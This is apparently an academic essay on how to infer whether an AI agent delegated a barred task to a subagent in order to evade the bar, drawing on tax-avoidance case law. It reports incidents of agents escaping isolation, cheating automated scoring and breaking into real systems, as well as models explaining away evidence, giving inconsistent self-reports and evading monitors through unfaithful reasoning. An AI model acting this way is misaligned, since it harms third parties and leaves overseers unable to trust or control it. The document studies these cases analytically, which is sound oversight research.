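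Courts do not calculate this way. In *Burlington*, the Court of Appeal treated purpose as a question of fact that requires evaluating all the evidence. In *R v Adams* (1996), a rape prosecution that relied on DNA, the same court disapproved of asking jurors to combine evidence with a formula of this kind. Nor has anyone counted how often conduits and honest companies show each sign.

### Control, explanation and the alternative

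Authorities have usually done best when the person who could not obtain the benefit directly kept control of the money or property. The imaginary Irish subsidiary would have had to pay its parent whatever the parent decided, and the Honduran company in *Aiken* owed its lender every dollar of interest it collected. Burlington, by contrast, owed the Cayman seller nothing after the sale. But control alone is seldom enough, because every parent company controls its subsidiaries, including those it set up for ordinary reasons.

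The inference is much stronger when nothing else explains the intermediary. In *BlackRock*, only tax explained the British company's role, whereas Burlington had been buying Lehman claims for years. The other explanation can be disreputable. Cuellar's money was going to drug smugglers, Ethos was selling a tax avoidance scheme, and Osmond and Allen wanted to escape capital gains tax. Each of these aims explained the facts well enough that the purpose named in the statute was not proved.

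Judges also ask what would have happened otherwise, but the answer depends on the alternative they choose. HMRC compared Burlington's purchase with the Cayman company keeping its claim and paying the tax. But the market also had other buyers who would not have borne the tax, so HMRC might have lost the revenue even without Burlington's offer. In *Osmond* the suggested alternative was a dividend that nobody wanted. The comparison worked better in *Hart*, the Australian mortgage case, because the lender's agent had shown customers how an ordinary loan compared with the one they took. No court can rerun a decision without the tax, so judges have to reconstruct the alternative from what the parties considered at the time and how they and others in the same business usually behaved.

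## What it would mean for an AI to delegate in order to evade

When judges reconstruct a taxpayer's decision, they assume somebody made it for a reason. If an AI agent hands a forbidden export to a subagent, perhaps no person decided on the handover. Legal scholars disagree about whether the agent itself could have a purpose for a court to find.

### Whether an AI agent has intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do. They worry that people could therefore escape liability by using AI wherever the law requires intent. They propose that a court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose or knowledge from a human, the court could instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained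 and used the program acted reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin's best argument starts from the law's reason for using subjective tests, which is to protect people's liberty even if some wrongdoers go free. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, because a test that was easier for the plaintiff to meet would frighten people out of speaking. A program has no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to let its users benefit from a subjective test.

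Under their second remedy, a court in the database example would ask whether the company took reasonable care to make the export bar apply to subagents, and could answer from configuration files and test records. The presumption fits a purpose rule less well. Anyone can foresee that a subagent free of the bar will get the file, so the agent would count as intending evasion every time it handed the task to one, even if the company wanted it to send exports that way. In *BlackRock*, Lady Justice Falk rejected similar reasoning about inevitable tax relief.

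Looking to the people behind an agent also requires identifying them. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that the law has always dealt with nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that role.

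Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, was more concerned about evidence. People leave emails and memos and can be cross-examined, whereas a neural network spreads its decisions across thousands of artificial neurons, and even its makers may be unable to explain a result. If the makers could not foresee the result, a court can infer little about their intent. Bathaee thought strict liability would not help, because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. He suggested a sliding scale. Ordinary intent tests would still apply where AI only assists a human decision. Where it acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits people had set and how closely they had watched it.

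Bathaee was writing about systems that could not communicate their reasons. An agent built on a language model leaves a transcript, often with written reasoning, so the lack of records is now a less serious problem. His point about opacity still applies, because the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the action.

### Inferring purpose from conduct and design

Other scholars reply that courts have never needed to observe a mind directly. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes legal intent as a tool for assigning responsibility. Courts convict companies, which have no minds. In a well-known American case, a court enforced a contract against a man who said he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm.

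Gervais and Nay also tested whether an agent behaves in ways that courts treat as signs of intent. In 50 trials, they told an agent to build a web server with a login system, then introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent never switched to a different goal and rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. When all four kinds of fault were present, it abandoned the failing tools and tried something new, so it succeeded more often than in the mildest trials.

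This is good evidence that the agent could steer towards a goal, but the researchers had chosen the goal. The result is weak evidence of how an agent treats a rule. An equally persistent agent might work around a rule as if it were another fault, or might look for a route that the rule allows.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use an AI system's goals as evidence of what its developers intended. They would look at the reward function, which scores the system's behaviour during training, and at the examples the developers trained it on. If the developers rewarded the system for getting round copyright protection, that would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. A goal of maximising user engagement regardless of the consequences would instead point to recklessness or negligence. They would also use the system's risk predictions as evidence of what the developers could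 have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care the developers took.

Their main hypothetical is close to the database example. A user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot starts several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots, the user asked for something lawful, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang would trace the causes of the copying back to the human choices that made it likely.

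That could show what a system was for, but a particular handover may have had a different purpose, just as a particular loan may have a different purpose from the company's. Developers who never thought about subagents will also have left no sign of a purpose for them.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional actor. Evaluators would give it 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities:

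- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective
- foresight of consequences
- volition, or starting actions without a prompt
- commitment over time
- coherence between means and ends

The average score places a system in one of five levels. Scores of 4, 3, 2, 3 and 3, for example, average 3.0, which is level 3. The top level starts at 3.6. Developers could then supervise high-scoring systems more closely, or lower their scores by limiting memory or planning.

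Chiappetta and Mahari call this measure a proposal and have not validated it. It also describes a system's general behaviour, so two agents with the same score could delegate the same export for different reasons, one to use a specialist and the other to get around a prohibition. A very low score might still be useful because it would make a claim of deliberate evasion less plausible.

### A formal definition

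Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define what it means for an agent to intend an outcome of its action. In their simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. Lord Brightman distinguished the doctor's purpose from its unavoidable effects in much the same way.

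The definition also covers means. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and to resist being switched off, if it must do both to succeed. English law has not settled when a means counts as a purpose, but this definition does. Under it, the family in *Fisher* would have intended to escape the betting duty, because that was how the move to Gibraltar would save the business.

The full definition uses a causal model of the decision as the agent sees it. The model contains the agent's decision, the things that may depend on it, and utilities, which are numbers for how good the results are for the agent. A "setting" fixes all the background facts that the model leaves to chance. A "policy" is a rule for what to do given what the agent observes. Let *U* be the sum of the utilities. An agent following policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables **O** in setting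 *e* if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables **Y** that includes all of **O**. Each variable *Y* in it has a set of settings w(*Y*), and *e* belongs to that set for every variable in **O**.
2. Among the reference policies that the agent could have followed instead, there is a policy π′ such that

   expected *U* under π ≤ expected *U* under π′, with each *Y* fixed, in the settings w(*Y*), at the value it would have under π.

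3. The sets are minimal: no proper subsets of **Y** and the sets w(*Y*) satisfy the inequality.

The left side of the inequality is how well the agent expects to do with its actual policy, π. The right side is how well it would do with the alternative, π′, if it got the chosen outcomes anyway. If the right side is at least as large, those outcomes were the agent's reason for preferring π to π′.

**Y** can be larger than **O** because some reasons are enough only in combination. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction. She would not give for only one of these benefits, so she intends all three. The third condition excludes side effects, such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

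The settings exclude results that happen by luck. For example, a video recommender that aims to keep people watching does not intend that result on an evening when the viewer falls asleep with the app running, because its recommendation made no difference.

### Applying the definition to a handover

Ward and colleagues do not discuss delegation, but an example with invented numbers can extend their definition to it. An agent is not allowed to export records, but a subagent is. The file is worth 10 to the agent. On the same scale, the effort of using the subagent is 2, and the effort of exporting the file directly would be 1 if the job is easy and 5 if it needs a specialist.

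| What the agent does | Easy job | Specialist job |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates the export | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Tries to export directly, and the bar stops it | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Exports directly, with success guaranteed | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

For the easy job, direct export would be better than delegating, by 9 to 8, if it were guaranteed to succeed. The agent therefore used the subagent to get the blocked export through. For the specialist job, delegating would still be better, by 8 to 5, so the agent would have delegated even without the bar. On the simplest version of the definition, and with direct export as the only alternative, getting past the bar was not its reason for delegating.

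The answer for the specialist job is different under the full definition. If direct export were guaranteed to succeed and cost only 2, it would be worth 8, the same as delegating. Both changes are needed, because guaranteed success alone would make it worth 5 and the lower cost alone would make it worth −2. Both outcomes therefore belong to **Y**, and the agent intended both to get the export through and to save effort. A court that asks about "one of the main purposes" might accept that. A court looking for a dominant purpose would probably care more that the agent would have delegated even if direct export had been guaranteed to succeed.

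The result also depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. If the alternative is to do nothing, a guaranteed file is worth 10 for no effort, so the agent intended the export in both cases. But this shows only that it wanted the file. HMRC had a similar problem in *Burlington* when it compared the sale with the Cayman company keeping its claim.

Even the right comparison cannot show the handover was improper, because the numbers for the easy job could be the same if the company wanted exports to go through the subagent. An investigator would also have to ask what the bar was for, as the Court of Appeal asked about the treaty in *Burlington*.

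Nobody can write down the utilities of a real language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. An investigator fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent does what is best for it after any such intervention and switches policy only to gain something. They think GPT-4, the model they tested, came close enough to meeting this condition for the test to be useful, but they say it is unclear how far language models meet it in general.

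In one test, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about taking aspirin, and it told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. On the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

In another test that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm. An investigator who tells an agent that an export bar no longer applies could get a similarly misleading result, because the message also draws the agent's attention to the bar. Ward and colleagues' formal work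 also covers only a single decision by one agent, whereas a handover involves many decisions by two agents.

### Four explanations of the same handover

An agent that passes a barred job to a subagent may be evading the bar, but the same log entry can have at least three other explanations. The table shows what might distinguish them.

| Explanation | Why the subagent did the barred job | Evidence that would support it |
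|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The agent knew that the bar covered the job and used the subagent to get past it | The agent does the job itself when no bar applies, and its reasoning treats the subagent's freedom as the advantage |
| Ordinary division of labour | The subagent was cheaper, faster or better equipped | The agent delegates similar jobs when no bar applies, and the subagent contributes skill or tools |
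| A misread rule | The agent thought that the bar did not cover this job, or did not cover subagents | The handover stops when someone words the bar more clearly, and the agent reports it openly |
| Failure to pass the rule on | The agent or its software left the bar out of the subagent's instructions or permissions | The agent drops other rules too, including ones that do not get in its way, or the software is known to lose them |

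When an AI misreads a rule, its behavior can look much like defiance. *Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a currency-conversion assistant and broke its instructions in every run. When the tester spelled out the steps more clearly, the violations fell to zero in both versions of the test. The original wording probably caused the violations, though firmer wording might also restrain a model that had understood the rule all along.

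Whether a subagent inherits a restriction often depends on the software. ZeroClaw, a program for running agents, has two delegation tools. One starts another copy of the same agent, with no more permissions than the original. The other passes the job to a different agent with its own permissions and risk settings. OpenClaw's *Tool policy* describes a stricter design, in which subagents go through the same tool checks as the parent or target agent and then lose access to several more tools. An investigator therefore needs the configuration as well as the transcripts, because the same request could be harmless in one system and get past a limit in another.

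The explanations can also overlap. An agent may delegate a job to save time, then leave the bar out of its instruction because including it would make the job fail. The decision to delegate would then be innocent even though the wording of the instruction was not. Investigators would need to examine the decision and the wording separately, and experiments that change one fact at a time could help.

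### Reading beliefs and goals from the model

These explanations differ mainly in what the agent believed and what it was trying to achieve. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that researchers try to read both from a model's internal workings by identifying propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be true.

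Finding which concepts are active in a model is not enough to prove its purpose. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we found a complete proposition, we would still not know whether the model believes it, aims at it or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a system that would list a model's most important attitudes as they change. For the database agent, the log might read:

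- Judgment: I may not export these records.
- Judgment: The subagent may export them.
- Goal: Get the file.
- Action: Ask the subagent to export the records.

If the first judgment also covered exports through others, this log would rule out the possibility that the agent misread the rule. It would not prove evasion, because an agent that always delegates exports could have the same log. Chalmers also suggests "reason logging", which would record which attitudes led to which others. Proof of evasion would need a link from the second judgment to the action.

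Many philosophical theories explain an internal state's meaning by the information it carries and how the system uses it. Researchers have applied both ideas to a network trained to play the board game Othello. They found activity that showed which pieces were on which squares, and when they changed that activity to represent a different board, the network chose moves that suited the new board.

Goals are much harder to find than beliefs about a board. The Othello researchers used probes, which are small programs trained to detect a fact from a network's activations. To train a probe, researchers need examples where they already know the answer. They can look at the board to see where the pieces are, but they have no independent record of a model's goals.

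Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into simpler features. It has found features for things like the Golden Gate Bridge, but Chalmers thinks it is better suited to concepts than to whole propositions, and sees no clear evidence that it finds goals. A chain of thought is already in sentences and may mention goals, but it can misstate the model's reasons and leave out important ones. Chalmers also notes that what a model's state refers to may depend on the world outside the model, so an interpreter may need facts about the agent's surroundings.

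Some critics object that AI systems have no minds and so cannot believe or want anything. Chalmers answers that researchers can use a thinner notion of belief and desire. A thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another, whether or not it has a mind. Ayres and Balkin could accept that an agent has goals in this sense and still deny that it has intentions like a person's. Such a goal might explain why an agent delegated, but it would not show that the agent deserved blame.

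### Documented cases

There are few public reports of agents using a subagent to get past a limit. One close case is an undated bug report from a user of the coding tool Cursor, *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*. Ask mode is supposed to let an agent read files but not run commands or change anything. The user reported that an agent in this mode had started a subagent that could run commands and told it to query a database on the user's computer. The user stopped the subagent because Ask mode had not.

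A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, agreed that the restriction should also apply to subagents and mentioned similar reports. The title calls this a bypass, but the software had offered the agent a tool that it should have withheld in that mode. The simplest explanation is that the software failed to pass the restriction on. The other explanations remain possible because the report doesn't include the agent's reasoning or show what the agent would have done in the ordinary mode.

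A much larger incident in July 2026 involved a different kind of delegation. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat the test's automatic scoring.

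One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Its written reasoning included the line "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything" and mentioned concerns about duplicated effort.

The agents were plainly getting round the limits of their test, but the coordinator's stated reasons for delegating sound like ordinary division of labour. The agents it delegated to were also supposed to stay isolated, and METR does not say it chose them because they were free of a rule that bound it. An investigator could therefore find that the project as a whole was evasive without finding that any particular act of delegation was.

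Such a finding also does not require malice. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. An agent could set out to get past a limit solely to finish the task it was given.

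## An AI agent's records and its answers to questions

To learn why an agent handed over a task, an investigator can start with the transcript the agent produced at the time, much as a tax authority starts with a company's emails and minutes. The investigator can also question the model, as counsel would question a director. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used both methods extensively in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) to try to explain why several of them had broken into real computer systems. Each model worked alone, so applying the findings to delegation goes beyond what Anthropic studied.

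### What a transcript contains

In some respects a transcript is better evidence than anything a tax authority receives. A company's planners can settle the important points by telephone, but an agent reads its instructions and uses its tools through software that can log every step. One of Anthropic's transcripts covers nearly 1,900 actions and includes the reasoning the model wrote between them. The model wrote this reasoning as it worked, so nobody has to rely on a memory reconstructed years later, which worried the judge in *Gestmin*.

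A complete log is useful only if someone finds it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The search missed some runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed them only in August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluation group METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including subagents' logs, and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the first scan picked out. The review found nothing else as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts, so the result depends on an AI model's reading of other AI models' records.

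The log can also differ from the text the agent was working from. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the software replaces earlier material with a summary, which engineers call compaction. This happened twice in the run of nearly 1,900 actions. If a summary left out a rule against an export, the agent might delegate the export without seeing the rule, even though the full log would show that it had read the rule earlier. An investigator therefore has to reconstruct the text the model was reading when it delegated the task.

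Outsiders may see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, including three from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 series. Anthropic gives customers only a summary of those three models' reasoning, so the researchers had to work from the summary. A litigant with the same access would also have only a summary.

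### Four incidents and a withdrawn explanation

The four incidents happened during security tests that an outside company had built. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
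|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down | Part of a simulated copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, in four separate runs | A real company that was taking part in the exercise |
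| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after trying and failing to end a task that had become impossible | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic first explained three of these incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reported that Claude had believed the systems it first encountered were part of the simulation. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own conduct. The explanation was plausible because the model had read that it had no internet access, and security exercises often contain realistic details.

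On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that reading. It said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could cause harm. It was most concerned about Mythos 5. (Anthropic later examined the same model's conduct in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).)

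The transcript already contained some of the evidence against the July reading. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that the package site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it wrote that publishing the package on the real site would be an attack and not acceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. In July, Anthropic quoted this passage and still accepted the model's conclusion.

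To test that conclusion, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received from its tools, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence that a system was real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It had attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in the other 27%.

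The method accounts for part of this gap. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was working on its task. They also hadn't read the statement that there was no internet access, and a person who knows about an exercise will reasonably interpret realistic details differently. The comparison is fairer for the research model, because Anthropic looked only at the period when it was deliberating about whether the internet was real. Its copies judged 66% of the evidence to be from real systems, against 31% in its own reasoning. This is good evidence that the situation swayed both models' judgement, but it doesn't prove that either knew the truth and wrote something else. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

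Anthropic also looked at conduct, as a court would. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, even while searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which a simulated exercise would be unlikely to involve. Five times, it responded to signs of a real system by writing that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of those steps was harmful in itself, so the remarks are only modest evidence that it was indifferent to the difference. When Anthropic re-ran the model with stronger signs that the systems were real, its actions hardly changed.

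Written reasoning can mislead an automated reader too. Anthropic uses an AI model to monitor transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning described a simulation and the monitor therefore treated the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half. In the research model's case, however, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing, and it found nothing suspicious in the actions alone. An investigator who discarded the reasoning as self-serving would have missed this incident, even though doing so would have helped them understand the first case.

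### Questioning the model

Anthropic's method of questioning has no counterpart in court. Its researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen point, added a message from a human asking about the situation, and let the model answer. They could discard the answer and ask again from the same point as many times as they liked, with the same question or a different one. Because each attempt starts from the same transcript, the model has no record of earlier questions and can't use them to work out what the questioner is after, as a human witness often can.

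Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points in the run whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect in as many as 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when the model published the package more than a thousand actions later. After the second compaction it jumped to about 40%. No single answer therefore describes what the model "believed" throughout the run. A court interested in purpose would care most about the moment of commitment. The model usually acknowledged the risk then, but knowing that an act may do harm is different from aiming to do harm.

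The answers also varied with the way Anthropic asked. When it described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. The model may also have inferred from the promise of privacy that there was something to confess. Under either explanation, its answers depended on something other than the evidence about the systems.

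When Mythos 5 did admit some risk, usually as a hedge such as "10% chance", Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases the model retreated, saying that its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner pointed out that it had promised not to proceed against a real target, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Anthropic concludes that at least one answer in each contradictory pair cannot be an honest report. The model had received no new evidence between the two questions, but the second question made its admission harder to reconcile with continuing. That makes the retreat look less like a sincere witness changing his mind on reflection.

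Opus 4.7 changed its position in the opposite direction. When asked whether its target was a real company, it said yes in 89% of answers. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes in 75% and was unsure in the rest. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system on the public internet. In every answer, the model conceded that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

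The second question was partly leading, which weakens that result. It described the target as a real company's live system and asked what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant of permission. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might have conceded regardless of what it had thought before. Researchers could check for this by putting the same question to a model that did have permission and counting how often it wrongly conceded. The first question was also flawed, because it asked for a yes, no or unsure, and the model's view was more complicated. When Anthropic asked more openly what the system was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company.

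But leading questions don't always produce concessions. Anthropic told the research model that it had explained away signs that the internet was real, and asked whether that was biased. Every answer agreed at least in part. Mythos 5 acknowledged bias in its own transcript much less often, in only about 23% of answers at a key point in the run.

Anthropic also questioned newer models about the same transcripts. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted bias in nearly every answer about Mythos 5's run, although neither had taken any of the actions in it. This is a serious problem for the comparison with testimony. A director who explains a decision is supposed to know something that is not in the file, but a model can give a fluent first-person account of another model's decision simply by reading the record. Its answer may be a good interpretation of the transcript and still add nothing to what a careful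 outsider could have worked out.

In a delegation case, the first agent is the better one to question, because the subagent may have seen only its own instructions. An investigator should question the first agent from the point just before the handover and start with open questions. For example, the investigator might ask which ways of getting the file it had considered, and only then mention the export bar.

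Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience can help researchers recognize the weaknesses of this evidence, but it doesn't remove them. Both kinds of evidence depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. Anthropic is also judging its own products, but it has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

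### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's answer or action. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide this into four requirements:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a written step would affect the result.
- **Causal dependence:** the result comes from the written steps and not from something else.
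- **Completeness:** the reasoning discloses every important cause.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet proper standards, such as those of logic.

Completeness does not require the text to describe every internal computation, only the causes that matter. For a handover, it may be the hardest requirement to check. An agent could write that the subagent is faster, which might be true and might have played a part in the decision, but leave out that the export bar did not apply to the subagent.

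Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by adding a hint that suggests an answer to a multiple-choice question. They then check whether the model switches to that answer and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues discuss an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's decision without further checks, though they would still use it for monitoring. They also note other researchers' warning that hint tests can make reasoning look less faithful than it is.

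The best evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from tests with harder hints. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested each of eleven models on 60 science questions that it could normally answer. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a label beside the question. A complex hint gave a rule, such as some arithmetic, that the model had to work through to find the suggested answer.

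All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and much of this following was silent. Silent following exceeded the chance rate by only 3 percentage points for two of the models, but by 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, silent following fell close to the chance rate for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always disclosed doing so. This is probably because a model can act on a simple fact without writing anything but needs written reasoning to work through a long calculation. The experiment cannot rule out that models are instead less willing to follow a hint once they have to reason about it openly.

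Duzan and Cooper Stickland obtained a less reassuring result with influences that nobody had flagged as important. In one test, a model chose between everyday options, such as two airlines. The researchers added a passing remark against the option it normally chose, such as a mention that the airline had faced criticism over its labour practices. In other versions, they also told the model to act on the remark and hide that it had done so. They then told an AI monitor which remark to look for and had it read the model's reasoning.

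When the remark changed the model's choice, the monitor detected its influence in 62% of cases if the model had been told to hide it, but in only 16% if the remark was casual. The order to conceal tended to appear in the model's reasoning, which revealed the influence. Also telling the model to focus on practical factors such as price and timing cut detection of casual remarks to 5%, but barely reduced their effect on the choice. A developer might add such an instruction for good reasons without realising that it makes the record less informative.

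Detection rates varied widely by task. The monitor detected 93% of the casual influences when models chose a software library for a coding job. In the everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51% when the model had to connect several scattered facts to make sense of the remark. This supports the finding about complex hints, but the monitor still missed about half. The strongest models didn't have to reason in writing until the chain reached 15 facts, while six were enough for the others. If that trend continues, more capable models will be able to act on more complicated considerations without writing them down.

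Whether an agent's reasoning discloses a fact may also depend on where the fact came from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) compares 15 models and finds that they disclose preferences at different rates depending on whether the preferences arrive in a user's message or a tool's output. An agent often learns from its tools what a subagent can do, so experiments that plant hints only in users' messages may be a poor guide to what the agent's reasoning would disclose.

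A model may also settle on an action before it writes any reasons. Delegation is usually a tool call, and Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written a word. When they altered the activations to push the decision the other way, the model often justified the new choice in its written reasoning instead of resisting it. The reasons a model writes before it acts may therefore not be why it acts, though its reasoning could still change an early decision, just as a person who leans one way can think better of it.

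These experiments suggest a rough guide for the database example, although none of them tested it. If the agent needed only to notice that the subagent could export records, it could easily have acted on that fact without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention in the transcript would be weak evidence of innocence. If the agent planned to move the file through several agents with different permissions, it would probably have written more down. A clear statement such as "the subagent isn't covered by the bar, so I'll use it" would be strong evidence of intent to evade, because an agent has little reason to write that when delegating ordinary work. But the agent might have written it because it misread the rule, not because it wanted to get round it.

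Developers can also spoil this evidence through training. Dhoot and colleagues warn that models might stop disclosing their reasons if training penalised them for reasoning that a monitor flagged. Earlier research found that such training can teach a model to hide its reasoning while the bad behaviour continues. The transcript would then be less candid, more like minutes written for a judge than a private email.

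### When a self-report counts as evidence

In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the philosopher Kristina Šekrst argues for a stricter test, under which a model's self-report is evidence of what it describes only if the word "I" refers to the system giving the report (the reference condition) and the state described helped to produce the report (the causation condition). If someone tells you that it is raining, you learn about the weather because the rain is part of why they spoke. You learn nothing about today's weather from a recording of the same sentence, even if the speaker was honest when she made it.

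Šekrst tested reports about consciousness, not purpose, and used small models whose developers had published much of their training data. One of them, OLMo 2, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers when asked plainly, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries.

The denials can be traced to the example dialogues that turned OLMo 2 into an assistant. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 2,664 times per billion tokens, or fragments of text, in those dialogues, compared with about 0.28 times per billion in a much larger collection similar to the one on which the model first trained. People selected the dialogues without access to the model's internal states, so the denials gave information about the dialogues and not about the model.

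From this Šekrst derives a test with three parts, all of which a report must pass:

1. Its content stays the same when the questioner reframes the question without changing what it asks.
2. "I" refers to the system itself under every framing.
3. Either training did not install that kind of answer as the default, or the answer demonstrably depends on an internal state. Researchers must be able to identify that state without relying on the report, and altering it must change the report while the question stays the same.

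No report in the study met the standard, though Šekrst thinks people's reports of their own experience normally do. For instance, a person under anaesthetic stops reporting pain. Šekrst also cites an experiment in which researchers planted a known concept in a model's activations and the model reported it about 20% of the time, with almost no false reports.

Šekrst does not discuss Anthropic's results, but the test excludes much of that evidence. Mythos 5 admitted harm twice as often when asked privately, so its admissions fail the first part. Opus 4.7's change of position is a less clear failure, because the second question asked for something new, the source of the permission. When Mythos 5.1 admits to bias in a transcript that Mythos 5 produced, "I" does not refer to the model that acted, so the admission fails the reference condition.

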